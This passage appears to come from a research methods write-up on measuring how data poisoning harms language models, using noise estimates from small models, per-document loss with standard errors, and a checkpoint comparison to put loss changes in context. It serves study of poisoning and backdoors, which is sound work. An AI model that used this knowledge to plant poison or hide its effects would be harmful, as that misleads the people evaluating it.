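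**Small models** can be used to estimate σ. The smallest model in the agent study took about 18 processor-days to pretrain, so four of them take as much processor time as one of the largest. But noise may change with model size. In Jordan's experiments, BERT-large was much noisier than BERT-base. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found a similar problem in a statistic calculated from the weights. Its spread between clean seeds roughly doubled from the 1.5-billion to the 7-billion-parameter model. Replicates at two small sizes would at least show whether noise grows or shrinks with size.

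**Loss on clean text** can detect changes too small to alter any benchmark answer. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose poisoning lowers the probability of a correct multiple-choice answer from 0.60 to 0.58. The model still chooses that answer, so its accuracy stays the same, but its loss on that answer rises by 0.034. Loss also provides a graded measurement for every token in a long text, whereas a benchmark question is scored only as right or wrong.

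The researcher calculates the difference in loss for each document, then takes the standard error over documents rather than tokens, because neighbouring tokens are not independent. If the differences between two models have a standard deviation of 0.02 over 2,000 documents, the standard error is 0.0004. As with benchmark questions, this standard error leaves out training noise, so measuring a change in loss also requires replicate training runs.

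A change of 0.002 in the loss is hard for a user to interpret by itself. One way to interpret it is to find an earlier checkpoint of the clean model with the same loss as the finished poisoned model. If that checkpoint comes 2,000 steps before the end of a 143,000-step run, the poison raised the loss about as much as skipping the last 1.4% of training would. The conversion is rough because the step size shrinks towards the end of training. Average loss can also hide damage to a narrow skill, so it is best used with a benchmark for the skill the poison is most likely to affect.
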